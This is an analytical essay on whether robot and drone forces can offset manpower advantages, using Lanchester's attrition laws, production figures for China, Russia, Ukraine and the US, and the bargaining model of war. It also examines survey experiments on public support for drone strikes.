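A country with three times as many soldiers as its enemy has a large advantage in a long war. Whether robot forces can cancel that advantage depends on how well each machine fights compared with a soldier, and on how quickly each side replaces its losses.

### Lanchester's two laws of attrition

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out the basic mathematics in a 1914 article that became a chapter of his book *Aircraft in Warfare*. He wanted to explain why armies should concentrate their forces. He reasoned that in ancient battles a man with a sword could fight only the man in front of him, so a larger army's extra soldiers mostly stood and waited. With rifles, everyone within range can fire at once, and the larger army can aim several rifles at each enemy.

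For a battle between S soldiers and R robots, his equations for modern combat are:

dS/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −s × S

Here r is the number of soldiers each robot puts out of action per day, and s is the number of robots each soldier puts out of action. Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

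r × R² − s × S²

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. When robots fight soldiers, the side with the greater strength wins. In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 men fight two groups of 500 equally good men, one group after the other. They destroy both groups and lose 293 men. If the two groups had fought together, the sides would have been evenly matched.

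The linear law covers Lanchester's ancient duels, in which each side loses men in a fixed proportion to the other however many are waiting behind. It also covers fire at an area instead of at a visible target, such as shelling a wood where troops are hiding. A larger force in the same wood fires more, but it also gives the enemy more to hit:

dS/dt = −r × R × S

dR/dt = −s × R × S

The quantity that stays the same is now r × R − s × S, so numbers count only once.

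### 3,000 soldiers against 1,000 robots

Suppose 1,000 robots fight 3,000 infantry. Under the square law, the sides are equal when r × 1,000² = s × 3,000², so each robot needs nine times a soldier's killing power. Under the linear law, they are equal when r × 1,000 = s × 3,000, so three times is enough. The arithmetic is the same whether people control the robots remotely or the robots choose their own targets.

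| Killing power of a robot compared with a soldier | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2,449 soldiers left | Draw |
| 6 times | 1,732 soldiers left | 500 robots left |
| 9 times | Draw | 667 robots left |
| 12 times | 500 robots left | 750 robots left |

If each robot has six times a soldier's killing power, the robots lose badly under one law and win comfortably under the other, so a general would need to know which law applied to predict the winner.

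A robot could reach the required ratio of nine by hitting three times as many enemies as a soldier does and being three times as hard to destroy. Under the square law, however, the easiest solution is to build more robots. With 2,000 of them, the required ratio falls to 2.25. A government choosing between one robot and two cheaper ones should therefore buy the two, unless each is less than a quarter as good.

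### How replacements change the result

Lanchester's equations leave out reinforcements, which are simple to add. Suppose each soldier disables one robot every 100 days, and each robot disables six soldiers in the same time. On the first day, the infantry disable 30 robots and lose 60 soldiers. Under the square law, the infantry win if neither side receives reinforcements.

If a factory delivers six new robots a day, only a fifth of the number initially lost each day, the robots win instead. Their number falls to about 200 after three months, but by then only 600 soldiers remain, and the robot force starts to grow again. It eliminates the last soldiers after about four and a half months.

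Reinforcements can reverse the result again. If 20 new robots arrive each day, the infantry need at least 36 new soldiers a day to win. In a long war, the rate of reinforcement can matter more than the initial size of each army.

Russia recruited about 27,000 men a month in the first half of 2026, while Ukraine ordered just over 3,000 ground robots a month from January to July. Ukraine also receives hundreds of thousands of flying drones a month, so for now Russian recruits mainly face these rather than ground robots.

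### Where real battles break the model

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's equations describe two isolated forces, and that chance makes real battles diverge from their predictions. Attempts to reproduce particular historical battles have given unsatisfactory results. Lanchester accepted that no equation could include morale, training or leadership. He defended his approach by pointing out that governments and newspapers already counted armies, which is a cruder form of mathematics.

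The square law assumes that everyone can see and hit everyone else. In Ukraine, defenders hide and attackers have to move, so the two sides often fight under different laws. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) mentions a mixed version that the American analyst Seymour Deitchman proposed for ambushes. The ambushers aim at men they can see, while their victims fire into the area where they think the ambushers are. A drone crew in a cellar has a similar advantage. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws, in which case each of the 1,000 robots needs about 5.2 times a soldier's killing power.

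Drones also differ from rifles in how they do damage. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that they behave more like missiles, which arrive in groups and can be shot down. For such weapons, the American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a different model in the 1990s, in which:

units lost = (missiles that would hit − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to destroy one unit

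Suppose ten armoured vehicles can each shoot down three drones in one attack, and two hits destroy a vehicle. If 25 accurate drones attack, none gets through. Doubling the attack to 50 lets 20 through, which is enough to destroy all ten vehicles. A side that can send more drones than the enemy can stop therefore has a large advantage.

### What strength then depends on

A country replaces soldiers from its population. To replace machines it needs factories, parts, software and operators.

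China has the strongest position in drone parts. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, reports that China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and dominates production of the permanent magnets in their motors. It has already used this position by withholding batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker, in December 2024 and by restricting supplies to Ukraine while more parts flow to Russia. Some components cost up to ten times as much from other countries. China's lead in batteries is especially useful because, as Hosford (2026) explains in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, a battery that stores more energy for the same weight lets a drone fly further or carry more.

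More autonomous machines also need other scarce resources. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list AI experts, large datasets and chip factories, which a handful of countries have historically dominated. They cite the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that military power built on a scarce or controlled resource is also a weakness, because an enemy can attack or cut off the supply.

Stockpiled drones become outdated quickly. According to Davis, Russia and Ukraine often adapt to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. A million stored drones may be of little use once the enemy learns to jam their radio frequencies, unless the army can change the radios. An army therefore needs engineers who can redesign a machine in weeks and factories that can switch to the new version.

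Population still matters because unmanned forces need people to operate them. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research body, cites a statement by Ukraine's commander-in-chief that Russia plans to have 165,000 people in its unmanned forces by the end of 2026, about as many as it recruits in six months. More autonomy could reduce the number of operators needed. The Chinese state company CETC claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, and its engineers said on state television that the swarm can finish a mission without a signal. Hosford finds the claim somewhat credible because civilian companies in China report similar progress. But CETC sells to the army, and a demonstration does not show how the swarm would perform against jamming, deception and enemy fire.

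### Who builds how many

The best-known production figures are for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that an operator steers using a camera feed and usually crashes into the target. The table draws on *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), and on an essay from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. The Russian figure comes from www1.ru's *Russia increases FPV drone production to millions of units per year* (2026), the Chinese order from Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* and the figures for ground robots from UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

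| Country | Flying drones | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| China | No official total; an arms company reports a government order for almost 1 million | No official total |
| Russia | About 7.3 million FPV drones planned for 2026 | No official total |
| Ukraine | About 4 million drones and robots of all kinds in 2025; 10 million drones a year by mid-2026 | More than 22,000 ordered from January to July 2026 |
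| United States | Fewer than 3,000 delivered by mid-2026, of 22,320 ordered under a Pentagon drone programme | More than $115 million committed in 2026 |

These numbers measure different things, because the American row covers deliveries under one programme and the Russian row covers a plan. The Russian plan is also close to an estimate of how many FPV drones Russia uses, so both numbers may come from the same calculation. That estimate, which www1.ru attributes to foreign sources, is 830 drones an hour, or 7.3 million a year. MiGFlug's *Russia to Produce 7 Million FPV Drones in 2026* attributes a similar figure to a senior Ukrainian commander, who has reason to emphasise the threat.

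Ukraine's figure of 10 million drones a year is probably its factories' capacity rather than their actual output. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, Ukraine also uses 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year, and a country at war is unlikely to store two-thirds of the drones it makes. ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* puts the capacity for FPV drones alone at up to 5 million a year.

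The United States is far behind in numbers. Tollast estimated in 2025 that three leading American makers of multirotor drones could together build about 48,000 a year, fewer than Ukraine uses in a week. The US Army plans to buy at least a million drones within two to three years, according to *China's drone production capacity* (2025), an Investing.com article. In ground robots, American programmes favour more complex autonomous systems over large numbers. At the Hoover Institution's figure of about $24,000 for a typical Ukrainian robot, $115 million would buy around 4,800.

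China's production capacity is the most important unknown. RUSI's article repeats an estimate that China's civilian factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to. That seems far too high, because it is about 300 times China's whole drone fleet, which Datenna's *Civilian Skies Military Ties* (2026) puts at 3.29 million or more. But even 1% of the estimate would exceed the 7.3 million drones that Russia plans. China also installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, and these can help make military machines.

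### Who gains and who loses

China probably gains the most from robot forces. It already has a large army, but its workforce will shrink by at least a quarter by 2050. It can replace some of the missing recruits with machines that it makes better and more cheaply than anyone else.

Robot forces strengthen Ukraine relative to Russia. Russia has more than three times as many people, and the square law would multiply that advantage if the two countries fought with infantry alone. But they make drones in roughly similar numbers. Russia still benefits from its friendship with China, and Ukraine's factories depend on many of the same Chinese parts as Russia's.

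The United States has an advantage in autonomy software, which RUSI's article credits partly to the makers of self-driving cars, and it has the money to build factories. But if a war started soon, it would have few drones and a supply chain that its most likely opponent partly controls. Smaller rich countries have the same problem more severely. Taiwan, for example, expected to make only about 10,000 tactical drones in 2025.

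Countries whose main military asset is a large number of poorly equipped soldiers stand to lose. North Korea is the clearest example, though it can learn from Russia and buy from China. Drones are easier for a poor country to import than a modern air force. They give it some defensive strength, but it cannot keep replacing the drones it loses if the seller stops deliveries.

### Mass attacks by machines

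An infantry attack usually fails long before the last attacker falls, because frightened and exhausted people stop, hide or retreat. Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer who fought in Afghanistan, expects machines to remove this limit. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (Salinas, 2024), he writes that autonomous units will keep advancing past burning robots, without pausing to evacuate the wounded, until their programming stops them. He also expects that robots in defence will normally fight until all of them are destroyed.

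This can make a large difference to Lanchester's result. Suppose the 3,000 infantry retreat after losing 30% of their number, while the 1,000 robots never stop. Under the square law, each robot then needs about 4.6 times a soldier's killing power to win, instead of nine times. Under the linear law, it needs only 0.9 times, so robots slightly worse than soldiers could still win. If both sides use robots, neither has this advantage, and the side with more or better machines wins.

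Remote-controlled robots can also attack in this way, because their operators are not in danger, but the attack stops if the radio link is lost. Although the robots feel no fear, a commander may still call off an attack to save expensive equipment.

A ground robot can already cost less than recruiting a soldier. In 2024 the federal and city signing bonuses for a recruit in Moscow came to about $26,600, while a Ukrainian ground robot cost $24,000. The government also pays the soldier's wages and compensates his family if he dies. A government that accepts heavy losses for small gains might therefore prefer to lose robots instead of soldiers, even if it cares only about money.

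But a mass robot attack must also be cheap compared with the defence. Tollast reports that some small drones cost several hundred dollars. If each costs $500 and defenders need ten to destroy a $24,000 robot, they spend $5,000. The attacker gains an advantage only if the defenders need more than 48 drones per robot, or if the robots arrive faster than the defenders can launch drones. Neither happened when 28 robots attacked near Lyman in November 2026.

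Russia has tried a related approach with crewed vehicles. Trench Art's *Russia's New Tank Tactic* (2025) describes armoured columns that drive straight through the drones in the hope that a few vehicles survive. Some sometimes do, because most Ukrainian drones miss or fail to destroy their targets. As in a human wave, extra vehicles improve each other's chances while the defenders are overloaded. With uncrewed vehicles, a country could repeat such attacks for as long as its factories could replace the losses. The advantage would then depend on how many machines a country was willing to lose, rather than how many men.

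### Attack and defence

On the ground, drones have so far helped defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs to gather enough troops to take and hold a position, but a large group attracts drones from every direction. Davis calls this the "mass effect" and concludes that troops have to cross the kill zone spread out, come together briefly to attack, and spread out again before the enemy can respond. In 1914, Lanchester similarly warned that cavalry caught in the open by aircraft would have to disperse widely or hide in the woods.

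The attacker has the advantage at long range. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025. According to RUSI's article, the United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors during the 2026 war with Iran. Replacing them will take four to five years. Each interceptor costs millions of dollars, while many of the drones cost a few thousand, so a defender can shoot down nearly everything and still run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

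Neither advantage will necessarily last. Ukraine has begun to use cheap drones to hunt other drones, and armies are fitting vehicles with nets, jammers and automatic guns. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) thinks the rapid development of such defences makes it doubtful that aerial drones will dominate for long. If an army could clear drones from the sky over even a few kilometres of front, its vehicles could move again, and ground robots might become useful mainly to the attacker.

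### What machines still do badly

Jamming can stop a whole robot force at once, which no machine gun can do to infantry. Fibre-optic cables protect some drones from jamming, but a cable limits range and can snag or break. Mines destroy robots as easily as they kill people. An army can accept losing a few robots to clear a path, though a wreck on a narrow track may block the ones behind it. Rubble, mud, stairs and dense woods are harder for a wheeled robot than for a person. Walking robots do not yet solve this, since AI robots in general still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited in RUSI's article.

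Robots need maintenance, which limits how many people an army can replace with them. Davis points out that soldiers on foot cannot move a heavy robot that has broken down, so somebody has to send a recovery team, perhaps under fire. People also have to change batteries, load weapons and update software. Davis quotes the British researcher Jack Watling's conclusion that "automation does not lead to leaner land forces".

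Robots can sometimes hold a position. Ukraine's NC13 unit has reported that one robot with a machine gun did so for about six weeks, with maintenance every two days. It could stop Russians from crossing the ground in front of it, but robots still cannot clear cellars or trenches, so Ukraine also needs some infantry.

Governing people after a conquest requires even more soldiers. Troops have to patrol towns, question witnesses, protect officials and distinguish a frightened driver from a bomber. The United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq at the peak in 2007, along with many drones and complete control of the air, and still struggled to keep order. In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson recalls the American general Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s against relying on aircraft and ships as the "cheap and easy way" to win. Ferguson argues that in a war for survival between technological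 equals, both sides will escalate until they need large numbers of people again. Robot forces are therefore more useful to a country that wants to keep an enemy out than to one that wants to rule the enemy's population.

### The case against a drone revolution

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle has long argued that armies survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and combining infantry, armour and artillery so that some pin the enemy down while others move. New weapons hurt armies that use these tactics badly much more than armies that use them well. In a 2023 article on Ukraine, Biddle pointed out that heavy tank losses are not new. Britain lost almost all the tanks it used at Amiens in 1918 within four days, yet armies kept building tanks.

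Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) applied Biddle's ideas to air warfare in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three common claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, let weak states catch up with strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. Air defences and jamming could stop the drones, ground troops could hide from them, and operating them required expensive support and skilled crews.

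The study covers only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly for many hours. Russia and Ukraine mostly use drones that weigh a few kilograms, and a crew can lose several in a day without much effect on the war. The finding about skill probably applies to small drones too, but the finding about cost does not, because the two sides could not use millions of drones a year if each needed expensive support.

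Salinas has become more sceptical since his article on fearless robots. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) compares drones with medieval cavalry. Salinas and LeVay think cavalry dominated because states could no longer train good infantry, and that drones are effective in Ukraine because Russia cannot coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft. They think a better army would advance quickly, overrun the drone operators and attack their bases from the air. They concede that Western analysts, themselves included, may have judged Russia too quickly by the standards of armies that avoid casualties.

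Evidence from tank losses partly supports the sceptics. *Pressure on the Tank?*, in the newsletter techwars, cites the French analyst Léo Péria-Peigné's estimate that drones accounted for nearly half of tank losses in 2025. Mines, artillery or breakdowns had stopped many of those tanks before a drone destroyed them. Drones were working in combination with other weapons, as Biddle would expect.

Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023 is harder to interpret. According to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Ukraine planned and trained to break through with infantry, armour, engineers and artillery working together. Its brigades had only a few months of training and little air support, so the failure does not show that a fully trained army would also have failed. But few armies could count on much more training or air support in a war against Russia or China.

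During Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in 2025, about ten Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy inflicted severe simulated losses on a NATO formation. Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* warns against drawing large conclusions from this, because nobody bombs the operators in an exercise, and the defeated troops had little experience of drones and could learn. Still, the result contradicts any assumption that Western armies already have the skills to make drones a minor problem.

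By August 2026 drones were causing most Russian casualties, and Ukrainian units at half strength were holding lines that once needed many more men. In September and October Ukraine retook more land than it lost. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that such changes together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how armies fight. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argued in August that small drones had not reshaped warfare or affected strategic outcomes. Events in Ukraine made the strongest form of this sceptical position harder to defend.

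The front still moves slowly, which gives the sceptics some support, because a weapon that had transformed war might be expected to bring one side victory. Their central prediction is also untested, because no well-trained army with control of the air has yet tried to advance on land against an enemy with millions of cheap drones.

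## Do robot forces make wars easier to start?

Robot forces could make a government more willing to go to war, even if they did not improve its chances of winning, because it would expect to lose fewer soldiers. Political scientists often analyse this effect with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a wasteful way to settle a dispute that the two sides could have settled by agreement.

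### How cheaper war narrows the room for a deal

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, the attacker has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1 in lives, money and damage.

The attacker can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war. The defender can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it would rather give up as much as 0.7 of the territory than fight. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the attacker between 0.5 and 0.7. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. In general it runs from:

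(attacker's chance of winning − attacker's cost) to (attacker's chance of winning + defender's cost)

Now suppose robots cut the attacker's cost to 0.02. The attacker can then expect 0.58 from a war, so the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.7. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, contrast this with nuclear weapons, which widen the range by greatly raising the cost of war.

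Both sides still prefer any deal within the narrower range to fighting, so the narrowing does not cause a war by itself. If they know each other's strength and can trust each other's promises, they should reach a deal, and the robots will only get the attacker better terms. For example, an attacker that already holds 0.55 of the territory had no reason to fight for more at the old cost, but it can now credibly threaten war unless it gets at least 0.58. The robots' main effect might then be more threats that succeed, with no increase in wars.

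The American political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight instead of reaching a deal. They have reasons to bluff about their strength, nobody can force them to keep their promises, and they can misjudge who would win. Each of these problems becomes more dangerous when states have little to lose by fighting.

When war costs less, a misjudgment of the odds is more likely to start one. Suppose the attacker overrates its robots and believes it has a 0.75 chance of winning, while the defender correctly puts the chance at 0.6. At the old cost, the attacker would demand at least 0.65, which the defender would accept. At the new cost, it demands at least 0.73, and the defender prefers to fight. Two states can settle as long as their disagreement about the odds is smaller than the combined cost of war, and here the robots have cut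 that cost from 0.2 to 0.12. New weapons also make such disagreements more likely, because nobody has much experience of how they perform.

A state with cheap robots will say that war would cost it little, but a state without them will bluff and say the same, because both want better terms. Suppose the defender does not know whether war would cost the attacker 0.1 or 0.02. If it offers 0.58, it avoids war and keeps 0.42. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 when the attacker's cost is high, but ends up in a war worth only 0.3 to it when the cost is low. The smaller offer is better on average if the defender thinks the chance of facing a low-cost attacker is under 40%. If the defender correctly puts that chance at 25%, it will offer 0.5, and the result will be war one time in four.

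Promises of future concessions are not credible when the balance of strength is about to change. Suppose the defender will soon have robots of its own, which will reduce the attacker's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45. The defender will then concede at most 0.55, whatever it promises today. At the old cost, a war now is worth only 0.5 to the attacker, so it can wait. At the new cost, a war now is worth 0.58, so the attacker does better to attack before the defender has its robots. A lead in robots may often be temporary, given how quickly Russia and Ukraine adapt to each other's drones.

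All these examples rest on the assumption that robots greatly reduce the harm a war does to the attacker. According to Walsh and Schulzke, drones reduce it most when the enemy can neither destroy them nor easily do other damage, as in American strikes on militant groups. Iran, by contrast, could still hurt Americans in 2026 by driving up the price of oil. A personal dictator who loses little political support when soldiers die also has less to gain from using robots.

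### The proposal to keep people on the battlefield

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make aggression politically easier, even though they generously assume that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Better engineering cannot solve this problem, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

If robots reduced the deaths in an average war by 60%, total deaths would still rise if wars became more than two and a half times as frequent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker countries to look for other ways of hurting an enemy whose soldiers they cannot reach, including terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. The attacking country would then suffer some of the harm that using robots had spared it, but civilians would bear that harm instead of soldiers. With fewer people at the front, journalists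 and elected officials would also find it harder to learn about war crimes or weapons that had failed.

Their main proposal is that armies should use autonomous weapons in combat only alongside a meaningful human presence. Manufacturers should not design weapons for places with no friendly people, and governments should not form combat units entirely from autonomous weapons. A supervisor at a distant base would not be enough, because the proposal is partly meant to ensure that an aggressor still risks the lives of its own people. The treaty talks in Geneva, by contrast, are mainly about human control over the weapons.

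The proposal would require governments to send soldiers into danger when machines could go instead. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armed forces have a moral duty to protect their soldiers as far as they can. The rule would also apply to a country defending itself, so Ukraine would have to risk soldiers it badly needs in order to discourage aggression by others. An aggressor might meet the requirement by sending a few volunteers or foreign mercenaries, whose deaths would cause little protest at home.

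Whether the sacrifice would be worthwhile depends on how much the prospect of casualties restrains governments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue about this restraint but do not measure it. The best-known experiments on the question are about public opinion.

### How much more popular drone attacks are

Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being the secretary of defense. Each participant chose one attack from each of five pairs. The researchers randomly varied six features of the attacks, including the weapon, the goal and the likely harm to civilians. They left out military casualties because a drone attack would always have had none and participants might have focused on little else.

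| Change to the attack | Effect on the chance that people preferred it |
|---|---|
| Ground troops instead of drones | −7.3 percentage points |
| Crewed aircraft instead of drones | −1.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| High instead of low risk of civilian casualties | −15.9 points |
| High instead of low chance of success | +18.3 points |
| Restraining a foreign state instead of fighting terrorism | −10.9 points |
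| Opposition instead of support from NATO allies | −8.2 points |

Participants preferred drones to ground troops, but success and civilian casualties mattered more than twice as much to them. Democrats and Republicans reacted to ground troops in nearly the same way. Participants had to choose one of two attacks, so these figures don't measure whether they wanted any attack at all.

In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke asked about a single attack. Participants read a news story about a US plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then rated the plan from 1 to 7. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and on 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They registered their research plans in advance.

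In the representative sample, people who read about paratroopers had 28% lower odds of giving the plan the highest rating than people who read about drones, after adjusting for differences such as age and party. If half of those who read about drones gave the highest rating, about 42% of those who read about paratroopers would. The difference was somewhat larger among the Mechanical Turk participants. Crewed aircraft were again about as popular as drones.

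People expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they thought all three methods were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that people preferred drones out of concern for American soldiers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people read in the stories that drones put no Americans at risk and that the militants probably could not attack the aircraft.

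American pilots have flown for decades against enemies who could seldom shoot them down, so the public already regards air strikes as fairly safe. Removing the pilot therefore changes little, which fits the similar results for drones and crewed aircraft. Ground robots could make a bigger difference, because they might let a government invade a country with as little political risk as it now takes in bombing one. Walsh and Schulzke expected ground robots to offer the same political benefit as drones by protecting soldiers, but predicted that autonomous weapons would be less popular than remote-controlled ones.

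Even so, they considered the effect too small to determine most decisions about going to war, though it could matter when the public is closely divided. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so President George W. Bush did not need drones to win them over. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran although most Americans opposed it. An extra seven points of support would probably have changed neither decision.

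### Whether people fight when they do not need to

Critics of drones also worry about moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where people may take less care of their property because the insurer will pay for part of any loss. The American scholars John Kaag and Sarah Kreps argue that drones have a similar effect on war. Drones endanger people in the target country but none of the attacking country's soldiers, so the attacking country's government and citizens may support attacks that are unnecessary or unlikely to work. This argument is about who gets hurt in a war, unlike Caverley's argument about the median voter, which is about who pays for it.

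Walsh and Schulzke tested the idea on about 1,150 Mechanical Turk participants. Each read about an American plan to use either drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi soldiers defend a bridge against militants. Half read that the alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and the other half read that they were not. If drones create moral hazard, people who read about them should care less about whether the alternatives would work.

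Good alternatives to the attack lowered the odds of stronger support for it by about 49% when the plan used drones, 37% when it used crewed aircraft and 55% when it used ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that fears of moral hazard were overstated, at least for the American public.

The result is good evidence against the idea that drones make people indifferent to alternatives. However, only about 380 people read about each weapon, so the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a weaker effect. The alternatives in the story were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops, so participants were partly choosing who should fight. A choice between a drone attack and negotiations might have produced a different result.

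Using precise weapons can also be politically damaging. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people read about an attack that killed civilians. Those who had learned beforehand that the weapon was accurate expressed more regret than those who had expected it to be inaccurate, although the outcome was the same. They were less concerned when the aircraft had a pilot on board. Voters may therefore be less forgiving when a robot force kills civilians, because its commanders cannot say that they were protecting their own soldiers.

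### What happens when the weather chooses the weapon

Walsh and Schulzke's comparison of drones and ground troops may have changed both the risk to American soldiers and people's assumptions about the war. The phrase "ground troops" implies that soldiers will be in danger, but people may also imagine a larger operation, a longer stay or a different kind of enemy. Leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, so the choice of weapon is a clue to what the conflict is like.

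In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) tried to separate the effect of using drones from the effect of what people assume about a conflict in which drones are used. James Igoe Walsh had co-written the earlier book, so he was testing his own result. Three new survey experiments led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. The weather is unrelated to the enemy's strength or the stakes, so participants had less reason to imagine a different conflict.

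Support for the attack no longer depended on whether it used drones or ground troops. If protecting soldiers had been enough to raise support, drones should still have been more popular. The earlier difference may have come largely from what people assumed about the conflict.

Protecting soldiers may still have some effect on support. The effect was modest in the earlier experiments, and surveys can miss a small one. Real leaders also choose weapons for reasons that have little to do with the weather, and voters guess at those reasons. A president might therefore find it easier to win support for a drone attack than for a ground attack, even if the soldiers' safety is not the cause.

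That advantage should fade as robots become common. If an army used robots in every operation, people would learn nothing about a particular war from the use of robots in it. So McDonald and Walsh's experiments are probably a better guide than the earlier ones to how the public would react to wars fought largely by robots.

### Experts and leaders

Surveys of the public leave out the people who decide on war and their advisers. In 2016, researchers at CNAS tried to get closer to this group by surveying 656 people they describe as experts. Nearly half had served in the military, and nearly half had worked with drones. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* compares their answers with those of 259 Americans and 263 Indians from Mechanical Turk.

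All participants imagined that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Half answered questions about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

- *Sending aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing them.* All three groups were more willing to send drones. Almost 52% of the American public approved of doing so.
- *Shooting down the other country's aircraft.* Among the American public, 72% approved if it was a drone and 45% if it had a pilot.
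- *Shooting down the next enemy aircraft after losing one of their own.* Among the American public, 23% approved after the loss of a drone and 64% after the loss of a crewed aircraft.

The CNAS researchers don't make clear how much less willing Americans were to send pilots than drones. They write that approval dropped "by 10 percent", but then describe the 27-point difference over shooting down aircraft as much smaller than that drop. The experts were also more willing to send drones than pilots, though the difference was smaller than among the American public.

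The answers suggest that drones encourage countries to take the first risky step but make them less likely to retaliate afterwards. This fits the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's theory that drones lead to more frequent but milder clashes. Indians' answers differed less between drones and crewed aircraft on the last two questions, and they were more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. The researchers suggest that India's long experience of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may explain this.

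Leaders' real decisions are harder to interpret. The United States launched about four drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007, about 35 in 2008 and about 120 in 2010. George W. Bush and then Barack Obama expanded the campaign with little resistance from Congress, although the country was not officially at war there. Neither president would plausibly have sent ground troops into Pakistan 120 times in a year. Drones therefore let them use force where the realistic alternative was often to do nothing.

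But the United States had owned armed drones for years before the campaign grew. Strikes rose sharply after officials loosened the rules in 2008 to let operators attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, instead of only identified leaders. The number of strikes fell to 48 in 2012, after criticism of civilian deaths and amid tighter rules. Drones made the campaign politically possible, but policy did much to determine its size. The campaign also consisted of raids, so it is weak evidence about whether a government with ground robots would launch an invasion.

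### Whether cheaper defence keeps the peace

Defenders can buy robots too. In the bargaining example, suppose the defender's drones lower the attacker's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 and destroy enough equipment to raise the attacker's cost of war back to 0.1. The attacker then expects only 0.3 from a war, so it has no reason to attack if it already holds more than that.

Drones may also reduce the defender's cost of fighting, say to 0.02. The defender will then concede at most 0.42, and the attacker has more reason to believe it would fight rather than concede more. But the bargaining range now runs only from 0.3 to 0.42, as narrow as when only the attacker had robots. Drones can therefore discourage a planned attack and still leave both sides exposed to bluffing and mistakes.

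*The LLM Mirage* (2026) supports the premise that cheap machines can make attacks expensive. It describes how AI helps low-cost drones, often built from commercial parts, destroy tanks, air defences and ships that cost vastly more. An invader moving such equipment across a border or a sea is vulnerable to these drones, but a defender may own expensive equipment too. The paper also warns that the trend is especially dangerous for the United States, whose forces depend heavily on aircraft carriers and advanced fighters. If China could destroy those cheaply, it might be less afraid of American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

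Drones have so far helped defenders in ground fighting and attackers in long-range strikes, so they may discourage invasions but make it more tempting to bombard a neighbour from a distance.

A defender's drones also deter less if the attacker sends machines. Losing 1,000 soldiers could turn the attacker's public against the war, while losing 1,000 robots at $24,000 each would cost $24 million, a small sum for a large state. Ukraine's defenders can try to make Russia lose soldiers for each square kilometre it takes, but they could not do this against an army of robots.

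Robots might strengthen deterrence by making threats more believable. Osama bin Laden said that the American withdrawal from Somalia showed that the country was unwilling to bear the losses of war, and a Chinese official made a similar point during a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. An enemy cannot count on casualties to drive out a robot force. The American political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), which drew on a survey of foreign military officers, that a threat can be convincing because the country making it could keep carrying it out for years. Robots would make an aggressor's threats more convincing for the same reason.

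Casualties can also draw a country into a war, and allies often rely on this. American troops in South Korea help deter an invasion partly because North Korea would have to kill some of them, which would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Robots might fight just as well in their place, but the CNAS survey suggests that Americans would feel much less need to avenge them.

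## Escalation and the ending of wars fought largely by machines

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace near Syria. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and the pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed Syrian rebels, hit a Turkish supply convoy, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions.

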